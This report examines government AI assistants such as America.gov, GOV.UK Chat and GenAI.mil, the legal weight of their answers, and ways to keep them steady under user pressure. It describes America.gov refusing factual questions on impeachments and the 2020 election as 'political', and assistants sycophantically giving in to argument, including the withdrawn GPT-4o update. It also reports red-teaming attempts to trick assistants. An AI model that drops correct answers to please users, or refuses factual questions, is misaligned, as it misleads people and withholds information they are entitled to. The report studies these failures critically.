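The question closely resembled a real American attack on a boat, in which a second strike killed two survivors of the first. The headline on Wilkins's article says that the Pentagon's assistant was telling staff that Hegseth's boat strike was "completely illegal". But the hypothetical specified the purpose of the second missile, which is disputed in the real case. Outside the Beltway's *Hegseth Ordered 'No Quarter' for Drug Boats* quotes a press report that the responsible military command told the White House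 it had meant to sink the wreck, which could endanger other ships, and not to kill the survivors. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman and former Marine, called that explanation absurd.

This doesn't make the assistant's answer wrong. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* argues that shipwrecked people are entitled to rescue, and that attacking them would break the laws of war even if the United States were at war with the traffickers. But an answer about a commander who wants to kill survivors applies to the real strike only if the real commander also wanted to kill them. Gil-White's question about "State S" has a similar gap between its description and the real events that readers are supposed to recognise in it.

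The GenAI.mil user got a sensible answer by asking one question, without repeated pressure, although the question contained the most important fact. Most of the current and former defence personnel who spoke to DefenseScoop were struggling to decide how far to trust GenAI.mil's answers, and the department had given them little guidance.

### GOV.UK Chat

In 2019, the US government's information site USA.gov introduced Sam, a chatbot that could help people deal with scams. *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the team drew a flowchart of all Sam's responses before building it. Users therefore couldn't have argued Sam into saying anything that wasn't written in advance.

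Britain's GOV.UK Chat writes its own answers, within limits. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe how it handles a question. Software first rejects messages that contain personal details such as a card number, and a filter blocks inappropriate messages. A model then decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. If guidance can answer it, the system finds relevant passages on GOV.UK and instructs Claude to write a reply from them and ignore what it learned in training. Another model checks the reply before the user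 sees it.

The developers of the GOV.UK chatbot also judge it on "reputational safety", meaning how well it avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content. UKAuthority's *DSIT begins new trials of GOV.UK AI chatbot* reports that during trials that began in late 2024, the chatbot's restrictions were meant to stop it from taking a political position.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results of two pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and all of them failed. That is a good record. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than

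1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.006.

That still allows for about 60 successes in 10,000 attempts, and the calculation assumes that the team noticed every success. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the safeguards had stopped every attempt in the latest pilot (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). DSIT, however, says that nobody can guarantee that every future attempt will fail.

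The 508 attempts are also the wrong kind of test for a political argument. A resident who asks four reasonable questions about a regulator isn't obviously trying to trick anyone, and the team might not count his questions as an attempt. The Government Digital Service doesn't seem to have published separate results for political questions, or for users who argue a point over many turns.

Such users may be rare on this service. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that after a limited release in March, some 7,800 people asked around 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. That is an average of about two questions each, so few people can have pursued anything for six turns.

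The restrictions don't guarantee correct answers on ordinary subjects. Assessors rated 90% of answers accurate, and many of the rest were incomplete rather than wrong. When the service launched, The Times reported concerns from its own tests, which included a question about tax-free childcare.

### realfood.gov's link to Grok

In early 2026, the Trump administration's website for its new dietary guidelines, realfood.gov, invited visitors to ask Grok about nutrition. GovExec's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) found that visitors could ask only a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up.

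The site at first invited people to "use Grok". After the news site Nextgov asked about this, the invitation changed to "use AI", but questions still went to Grok. The partisan blog Crooks and Liars (2026) complained that nothing warned visitors they were leaving a government site. According to Briefly's *US Government Deploys Elon Musk's Grok as Nutrition Bot*, a White House official called Grok an "approved government tool". Briefly also describes tests in which users got Grok to recommend vegetables to insert into the rectum.

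The government sends people to Grok but doesn't offer it as its own, so Grok is not strictly a government assistant here. But the new label made that harder to see. A visitor who clicks "use AI" on an official website could reasonably take the reply for official advice. If xAI controls the instructions, as seems likely, the government is associating itself with replies it can't easily correct.

### What an official name changes

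The day America.gov launched, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, posted a screenshot in which it named Biden as the winner in 2020. He called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", as The Straits Times reports. The joke works because of the official name. If he had quoted ChatGPT, he would have been quoting a company's product, but America.gov let him present the reply as an admission by his opponents. (Whether a government is legally bound by such words is a separate matter.)

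Schiff could have quoted America.gov in the same way if a user had argued it into calling a federal agency a murderer. Anyone who doubts an answer about grocery prices can look up the official figures, but no official finding would support the murder claim, and the government would have to disown its own service. After one well-publicised false concession like this, the government could more easily use the same excuse to dismiss correct answers it disliked.

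Foreign governments could use these replies too. A state broadcaster could report that the Pentagon's own assistant calls an American strike illegal, and leave out that the question was hypothetical. There seems to be no documented case of this, but it would take only a screenshot and a translation. Users with this motive may also try harder than ordinary users to get a concession, since one made under a government's name is more useful to them than one from a commercial chatbot.

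A government that worries about such quotations may restrict its assistant so much that it withholds facts. America.gov's refusals to answer about Trump's impeachments show how this can happen. The House of Representatives impeached him twice, and both votes are in the federal record. The question about his felonies is a little different because a state court convicted him, so a service for federal information might fairly call it outside its scope. But the assistant called both questions political instead of explaining what it covered.

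The underlying documents stay online when an assistant refuses to answer. But Trump promotes America.gov as a replacement for searching through thousands of government websites, and a refusal matters more as people rely on it for that.

America.gov may soon cover more politically sensitive data as well. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) describes a new Office of Personnel Management assistant that answers questions about the federal workforce, and a plan to connect it to America.gov. A user who asked how many civil servants have left since January 2025 would be requesting an official statistic that is also highly political.

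### Should an official assistant refuse political questions?

A public service has good reasons to stay out of political arguments. Its users include people who voted against the government and can't get a passport anywhere else. The government also can't easily check every reply before it goes out under the state's name. The Government Digital Service holds that GOV.UK Chat should give a partial answer, or none, rather than mislead someone.

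Refusal also limits what a government can do with the assistant. If an official assistant may argue politics, the people in power can instruct it to argue for them. Such instructions were what moved people's opinions in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, so a government with millions of users would clearly be tempted to use them. Outsiders can at least easily test whether an assistant follows a strict rule against political answers, whereas they would struggle to find a slight slant across thousands of answers.

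It is hard to decide what counts as political. America.gov replied to Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". But the result of a past presidential election is a matter of record, and Congress counted the votes. Calling it commentary suggests that it is an opinion, which suits a president who disputes it. This is a fault even if nobody intended it. Any party in power will have records it would prefer people not to ask about, and its own officials will decide where the rule against political commentary applies.

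Some politically explosive questions are too important to refuse. A pilot ordered to fire on survivors needs to know whether the order is lawful. An assistant for military staff that declined to discuss the law of armed conflict would avoid embarrassing headlines, but it would fail the people it was made for. It would do better to answer and add that the answer depends on the facts as the user described them.

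A more useful rule for a public assistant would be to report what the official record contains and not give its own verdicts. America.gov's early answers on prices and the election mostly did this. Under this rule, the city's assistant could tell the resident how long the drug's approval took and explain that murder requires an intention to kill, but it would not call the officials guilty. It could still mislead by omission if the resident asked only about slow approvals, so it should also mention the regulator's other recorded decisions.

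The rule also depends on the record being accurate. Asked about climate change, America.gov reported that "federal climate-science pages" attribute recent warming largely to human emissions. An administration that disliked this answer could rewrite the pages. The assistant might then report the opposite in the same neutral tone, even though no one had changed its instructions or argued with it.

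## What a government is bound to by its assistant's words

Imagine that a US federal agency requires landowners to get a permit before filling in a pond, and has an assistant on its website to explain the rules. A rancher asks whether she needs a permit to fill in the pond behind her barn, and the assistant says she does. She argues, and over the next few turns the assistant confirms that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, that the statute behind the permit rule never mentions ponds, and that courts have struck down rules that went beyond a statute. She then writes that the rule must be unlawful and that nobody has to obey an unlawful rule. The assistant replies, "You're right. The permit requirement is unlawful, and you do not need to comply with it." She fills in the pond, and the agency fines her.

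The assistant's conclusion can be false even if all its earlier answers are true. For example, a statute that covers "waters" may cover ponds without naming them. A protester could use the same steps to argue against a rule requiring a permit to demonstrate in a national park.

### Official words that are not official policy

The assistant's reply doesn't change the permit rule. A US agency normally makes such a rule by publishing a draft, inviting comments and then publishing a final version, and it has to follow much the same procedure to repeal one. Until the agency repeals the rule or a court strikes it down, the rule still applies to the rancher.

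But the agency did put those words in front of her, on a page where it invites people to ask about its rules. Blank and Osofsky's *Automated Agencies* (2025) studies automated legal guidance, their term for the chatbots, virtual assistants and other online tools that agencies use to explain the law. The two law professors had earlier examined these tools for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Their summary of that work, *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), describes officials who believed that the tools just provided "information" and were not a source of law. The officials were right that the tools are not a source of law, but millions of people use them every year to find out what the law requires, and few of them will have this distinction in mind.

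### When an official gives wrong advice

*Estoppel* is a legal rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it and been harmed as a result. If it applied to the government as it does to private parties, the rancher could argue that the agency can't fine her for doing what its assistant said she could do.

The leading American case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Richmond received a disability annuity for his years of civilian work with the Navy, and he wanted to earn extra money without losing it. He asked Navy staff about the earnings limit, and they gave him, orally and in writing, an outdated rule that Congress had changed a few years earlier. He earned too much, and the Office of Personnel Management denied him six months of benefits. A lower court ordered the government to pay, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed,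 holding that an employee's mistaken advice can't entitle anyone to a payment that the law doesn't allow.

The reason is that, under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury. When OPM rejected a later claim about annual leave, it explained that if officials' unauthorised statements were binding, officials could commit public money against the wishes of Congress.

The rancher isn't asking for a payment, so *Richmond* doesn't quite settle her case, but the broader rule is hardly better for her. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Estoppel*, an archived page from a manual for government lawyers, private parties generally can't use estoppel to stop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even if they suffer hardship. The Supreme Court has left open whether serious misconduct by officials might justify an exception, but it said in *Richmond*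 that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had ever reviewed.

The rule is hard on people who asked an honest question and got a wrong answer. But it is easier to justify for an assistant than for a Navy clerk, because users can keep starting new conversations until one gives the answer they want. If a single such answer bound the agency, anyone patient enough could avoid the permit requirement and publish the messages that worked.

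American courts are more willing to excuse reliance on official advice when the government wants to punish someone. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police had let demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, and the state then prosecuted their leader for demonstrating near a courthouse. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it would have amounted to a kind of entrapment. If prosecutors charged the rancher with a crime, she might try a similar defence, but she would have to show that she reasonably relied on someone with authority to explain the law. An agency's own assistant seems more like such a source than ChatGPT does, but her transcript would weaken her defence because the assistant first gave the correct answer and changed it only after she argued for the other one.

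### Disclaimers and records

An agency can try to prevent such disputes by telling users not to rely on its assistant. Blank and Osofsky don't think agencies have done this well. They say agencies often make automated guidance seem more personal than it is, overlook how people may rely on it, and fail to make clear that it gives users no legal protection.

ACUS adopted 20 recommendations based on the two researchers' report. It advised agencies to consider whether a person who relied on a tool in good faith should have a defence against a penalty, and to announce the decision prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's guidance should say so in the tool itself. According to UNC School of Law (2026), the researchers also proposed that agencies mark where the law is unsettled or has recently changed, show the dates from which provisions apply, keep records of the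 guidance they give, and test its accuracy.

An agency can easily add a disclaimer, but it may do little for users. The same agency usually promotes the tool as easier than reading the rules. According to the UNC article, people who can't afford a lawyer to check the answer are more likely to depend on the tool and less likely to notice a mistake.

Protection from penalties seems fairer. Someone who asked a plain question and got a wrong answer would still have to get the permit, but wouldn't pay a fine for the agency's mistake. The rancher has a weaker claim to this protection, and the agency would need the whole conversation to see why. A record kept by the agency could show the wrong answer, how the user got it, and the system prompt.

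The assistant might have prevented the problem by saying that the law was unsettled. It could have told her that the statute doesn't mention ponds, that a court might or might not read it to include them, and that the agency will enforce the rule in the meantime. It would then have conceded everything sound in her argument without suggesting that she could ignore the rule.

Blank and Osofsky did their research for ACUS before ChatGPT appeared, when a tool was more likely to give answers that officials had approved in advance. Testing such a tool for accuracy mostly means checking those answers. An assistant that writes its own replies can pass every check on its first answer and still give in to the user's argument on its fifth.

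### The airline that had to pay

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a customer because of what its chatbot had told him. Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. As Lerners, a Canadian law firm, explains, the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount retroactively. Moffatt didn't read that page. Air Canada refused his application, and he claimed the difference in price, which he put at C$880.

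The airline denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had said. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes Rivers's observation that "in effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". He rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and a customer had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

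Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, although people often say the airline had to honour its chatbot's promise. The airline owed Moffatt reasonable care to give him accurate information and failed to take it, and he suffered a loss because he reasonably relied on what it told him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning about the "separate legal entity" is hard to fault and applies just as well to a government. The agency chose to offer the assistant, so it can't blame the software, or the company that supplied the model, when the rancher complains.

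She would have difficulty showing that her reliance was reasonable. Moffatt asked about a policy and believed the answer. If he had first received the correct policy and then spent five messages arguing that a decent airline would make an exception, Rivers might well have decided differently.

She couldn't take this route in the United States either. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. So a federal agency can be responsible for its assistant's words in every ordinary sense and still owe nothing to the person they misled.

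### Promises by British and European authorities

English courts can sometimes hold a public authority to what it has said, under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*. In *ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled patients that a particular house would be their home for life, and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because breaking it without a strong enough reason would have been an abuse of power.

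The doctrine has limits that matter when a user has argued an assistant into a concession. In *ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), a case about tax advice, the court required a statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". It also expected a taxpayer who asked for a ruling to disclose everything relevant. A notice that an assistant may make mistakes is arguably a relevant qualification, and so is the assistant's earlier answer. Courts are also reluctant to let an authority's statement override a statute.

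The rancher would therefore probably lose in England too, but the judges would have to look at what the assistant told her and how she got it to say that. In an American enforcement case, the court might not need to consider the conversation at all.

EU law has its own version of the doctrine, which protects people who received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. An assistant that first says a permit is required and then calls the requirement unlawful has not given consistent assurances. The EU's AI Act requires, with some exceptions, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty doesn't settle whether a public authority must stand by what the system tells them.

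No one in these cases argued a machine out of its first answer, so predicting how judges would treat the rancher's transcript is partly guesswork.

### Rules for the models that agencies buy

The US government has also made rules about the models themselves. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order's examples of what it is meant to prevent include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Pope, when generating images, and one whose output said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

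The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* that December (Vought, 2025). The guidance sets out what agencies should ask of the companies that sell them models.

| Subject | The order (July 2025) | OMB's guidance (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Agencies may ask how training affects accuracy and how system prompts deal with disputed information |
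| Neutrality | Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them | Agencies may ask for the results and methods of bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts |
| Disclosure | Vendors may show their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and should not normally have to reveal a model's parameters | Agencies must request a usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs |
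| Enforcement | If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays to remove the model | Agencies should make the terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem |

The neutrality principle allows a developer to build a political judgment into a model as long as users can readily find out about it, so it works largely as a disclosure rule. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", but Vought leaves out the example when he restates the principle, so his version could apply just as well to a model with a conservative slant.

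The guidance covers any language model that a federal agency or military department buys, however the buyer uses or modifies it. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. Under a footnote, agencies may decide they need more documents for public-facing models. An assistant such as America.gov's therefore doesn't automatically get a stricter check than a tool that summarises internal reports.

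Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and no later than when they use an option to extend them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### What the rules say about a long argument

Neither text mentions conversations of more than one turn. The nearest provision is the exception for judgments the user prompted. It is meant to let a model write a partisan speech on request, but it would probably also cover the rancher's assistant, because the developer didn't intend the model to condemn permit rules and the rancher prompted that judgment herself over several messages.

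The truth-seeking principle is more promising. It applies to any prompt that seeks "factual information or analysis", whether the first or the sixth. An assistant that flatly calls a rule unlawful when no court has said so fails to acknowledge uncertainty, and the agency could report this to the vendor as a violation. The vendor might answer that the rancher's last message demanded agreement rather than information. The order doesn't specify which reading is correct, and it gives her no rights she could enforce herself.

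An agency could use OMB's longer list of optional questions to ask a vendor for the results of *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and insist that some of the testers argue for many turns. It could also ask what instructions the system prompt contains for handling questions open to interpretation. But an agency that asks only for what the guidance requires may never learn how its assistant behaves after the first reply. The guidance's example of a bias test uses paired prompts, which usually compare single answers.

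### Pressing private companies about political answers

The US First Amendment protects private speakers from the government but leaves the government largely free to choose its own speech, including by choosing an assistant that stays neutral. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that strongly oppose the administration's wider AI policy, accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. Under the order, the government should hesitate before regulating how privately sold models work.

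In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Several had put Trump last, which Bailey considered plainly wrong given Trump's support for Israel. He argued that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting such answers as neutral facts, and he demanded internal documents about how they shape their chatbots' replies.

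A state can act against a company that advertises unbiased answers and secretly rigs them. But Bailey's evidence was a single question, and a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which is hard to prove false under a consumer law. Bailey also demanded that Microsoft explain its chatbot's ranking, although The Verge noticed that the chatbot had declined to rank anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, made a more developed argument a year later. Trump had ordered it to do so the day OMB issued its guidance. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers by steering its model's answers away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. It mainly targets Colorado's Artificial Intelligence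 Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC (2026) invited comments until 31 July and doesn't seem to have adopted a final version since.

The FTC reasons that AI companies market their products as giving the best answers they can, so a hidden ideological aim breaks an implied promise. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), errors that come from the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concern. A company can also reduce its risk by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect.

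Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC has assumed, without showing, that companies promise political neutrality. He argues that the agency's own standards require outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand a claim when its meaning isn't evident from the claim itself. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, adds that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the FTC's claim that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them. But people may skip the check because little depends on the answer, so the figure doesn't show that they believe a company has promised them political neutrality.

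The three advocacy groups object on principle. Developers can't avoid making choices when they train a model to answer questions, so there is no untouched version that the FTC could tell them to restore. The groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They also warn that a future commission could use the same power to declare a model's answers on climate science or vaccines inaccurate.

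The comparison with newspapers is strong as constitutional law, but it describes users less well. Most readers know that a newspaper has editors with opinions, whereas a person who asks an assistant about a president may not suspect that anyone shaped the answer. This difference is the best argument for requiring some disclosure. It doesn't justify letting officials decide which answers are accurate. The proposal gives reason to suspect that they would, since its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'".

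The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the Missouri letters. Inside Privacy lists changes made in response to political or public pressure among the conduct that could concern the FTC. Bailey and the FTC both enforce consumer protection, but if a company had quietly moved Trump up its ranking to satisfy Bailey, the FTC might have considered the change deceptive.

The FTC's view that it is reasonable for consumers to trust what a company's assistant tells them is just as awkward to reconcile with the law on the government's own advice. The rancher trusted a federal agency's assistant, and the government's lawyers would argue that she did so at her own risk.

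If she had used a commercial assistant, the FTC's theory would probably not have helped her either, because giving in to argument looks more like a technical limitation than a hidden agenda. The theory might apply if a company knew that its training made the assistant agree with users, and kept that training because agreement made them return. Pleasing the customer would then be an undisclosed aim that competes with accuracy, and the FTC could pursue it without deciding which political answers are correct.

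## What has been tried to keep assistants steady

Developers can make an assistant steadier through training, and deployers can do it through the system prompt or the software around the model. It is hard to reduce unjustified changes of position without also preventing justified ones, and many tests have measured only one of the two.

### Training for firmness and openness together

One way to train a model to hold firm is to show it many bad arguments, each followed by a refusal to give in. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) prints a training template in which someone argues for a wrong answer, and the sample reply names the persuasion tactic, calls it "a rhetorical technique designed to influence opinion", and repeats the right answer. Because the other person is wrong in every example, a model can do well by rejecting every argument. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a model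 trained only to resist withstood every new form of pressure in the test, but it updated just 1% of the time when it should have.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, proposed *persuasion-balanced training*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some more accepting and some more resistant, and each reply led to its own continuation, so the conversation branched like a tree. Every reply *y* then received a score:

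*s*(*y*) = *c*(*y*) + the sum of the scores of the replies directly after it,

where *c*(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model has the right answer and its partner argues for a wrong one. If the model resists and two more correct replies follow, its reply scores 3. If it gives in and nobody mentions the right answer again, its reply scores 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. When the partner is the one who is right, the same rule usually favours giving in. The researchers balanced the two kinds of example, because resistance would otherwise have been more common.

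The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on new trivia conversations, half with a misleading partner and half with a correct one.

| Extra training | Kept a right answer (%) | Accepted a correction (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training this model only to resist persuasion nearly stopped it from accepting corrections. It also didn't help the model keep its right answers, probably because some training runs produced models that refused to answer at all. The same training did help a smaller Mistral model keep its right answers, but the share of corrections that model accepted fell from 66% to 22%.

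Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when a balanced model changed its answer. This depended on the probability the model assigned to its own answer and to the rival one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia, where the more plausible answer is usually right. But in politics, plausibility depends on the texts a model has learned from, so the same training might only make an assistant hold more firmly to its existing lean.

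Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on Llama 3.1 8B in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, with three rounds of persuasion. Half of their table covers academic and professional knowledge, and half covers safety questions with one safe answer.

| Method | Knowledge: gave up a right answer (%) | Knowledge: accepted a correction (%) | Safety: gave up a right answer (%) | Safety: accepted a correction (%) |
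|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Cautious system prompt | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Training to resist only | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Balanced training | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up most of its right answers under persuasion. This is probably because safe answers resemble each other, so the model could learn to recognise them. Its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion also rose, from 72% to 89%. Political claims don't resemble each other in this way, so the knowledge results are probably a better guide to them.

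Ma and colleagues trained four small models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, but still found a trade-off between the two in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Yielding to pressure and accepting evidence relied on many of the same components inside the models, which may be why training has trouble separating them.

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compared three methods on 800 medical questions. The overall score also counted whether a model kept its correct answers under pressure.

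| Method | Accepted a valid correction (%) | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' method | 98.0 | 35.7 |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 78.4 | 68.4 |
| R-FT, which aims at firmness | 59.7 | 90.0 |

R-FT looks best overall, but that depends on the mix of questions in the test. If the overall score is the share of all questions handled properly, R-FT failed on 10% of questions. Since it rejected 40% of corrections, corrections can then have made up at most a quarter of its test. An assistant that makes more mistakes, or has better-informed users, would benefit less from the same firmness.

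### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

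OpenAI's routine tests of the model had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

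OpenAI then said it would include sycophancy tests in its launch reviews and would block a launch over bad behaviour even if user trials went well. It promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes.

The episode shows why user satisfaction is a poor test of steadiness, since users are likely to rate an agreeable assistant highly. But in its account, OpenAI discusses flattery and emotional validation, not political arguments, and doesn't say how sycophantic a model would have to be for the company to stop a launch.

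### Instructions in the system prompt

In its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to use system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. A deployer can do the same without retraining anything. Hong and colleagues tested four such prompts on the 11 conversational models in SYCON-Bench:

- **You** describes the model as an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning.
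- **Andrew** gives the same description to a character called Andrew and has the model answer as him. The idea comes from research on people who talk to themselves in the third person to gain distance.
- **Non-sycophantic** is meant to tell the model not to defer to the user's opinions.
- **Combined** uses Andrew and tells the model to ignore the user's opinions.

The table gives the average number of turns, out of five, for which some of the models kept their assigned side in the debates.

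| Model | Ordinary prompt | You | Andrew | Non-sycophantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.32 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 2.81 | 4.56 | 1.76 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 3.87 | 2.96 | 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 4.16 | 3.27 | 4.40 | 3.88 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.86 | 4.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.44 | 4.75 |

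According to the paper, the third-person prompt reduced sycophancy in the debates by up to 63.8%. The paper doesn't say which model this was, but the figure fits Qwen2.5 7B:

(4.02 − 0.83) / 5 = 0.638.

The figure is therefore the number of turns one small model gained, as a share of the five-turn maximum. Across all 11 models, the median gain was 0.24 turns, or about 5% of that maximum. Three of the larger models did very slightly worse with Andrew, although they had already been close to the maximum.

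The third person seems to matter for small models, because the You prompt has nearly the same description and helped them far less. The reason is less clear. The third person might distance the model from the user, or the model might just be better at staying in character than at holding a position. The comparison with the non-sycophantic prompt is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix prints the same debate wording for that prompt and the You prompt, perhaps by mistake.

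The results differed in the other scenarios. When users pushed stereotypes, the combined prompt raised DeepSeek-v3 from 1.99 turns to 4.25 and GPT-4o from 1.23 to 2.82. No prompt helped consistently when users pushed factual mistakes. The non-sycophantic prompt for that scenario told the model to ignore any comments, opinions or corrections from the user and trust its own knowledge. That instruction can't do much harm in a test where the user is always wrong, but in a real product it could lead the city's assistant to disregard authentic minutes showing that officials meant patients to die.

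Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also bias it against the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 both sides of 60 private disputes, for instance between roommates, and changed only which side belonged to the user. On average, this moved the model towards the user by 9.3 in log-odds, about the distance between a 1% and a 99% chance of siding with someone. When they told the model not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9, roughly the distance between 5% and 95%.

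### Changes to the product

A deployer can also change the software around the model. Most tests of such changes have involved other problems, so applying their results to long political arguments is an extrapolation.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Limiting the subjects | Tested in public pilots against attempts to trick the assistant |
| Answering from cited documents | Tested for accuracy in the same pilots |
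| Repeating the deployer's instructions | Reminders of a goal tested in simulated customer-service conversations |
| Ending or restarting long conversations | Used in a product, but only proposed here as a remedy for political drift |
| Comparing the stance with a fresh answer | Tested on private disputes |
| Recording claims before the user replies | Tested on code, reports and academic questions |

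The pilots of GOV.UK Chat limited the subjects the assistant could discuss and drew its answers from official guidance. All 508 attempts to trick it failed, though it is unclear which safeguard stopped them. A ban on politics can also block factual answers, as when America.gov refused to say who won the 2020 election. With documents to cite, the city's assistant could more easily report the record without giving a verdict, by pointing out that none of its sources shows an intention to kill.

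Repeating the system prompt has few drawbacks besides a longer context. Dongre and colleagues found that reminders of a goal reduced drift, but reminding the city's assistant to explain local health services would give it no guidance on accusations of murder. Repeating the prompt can help only if the prompt covers such accusations.

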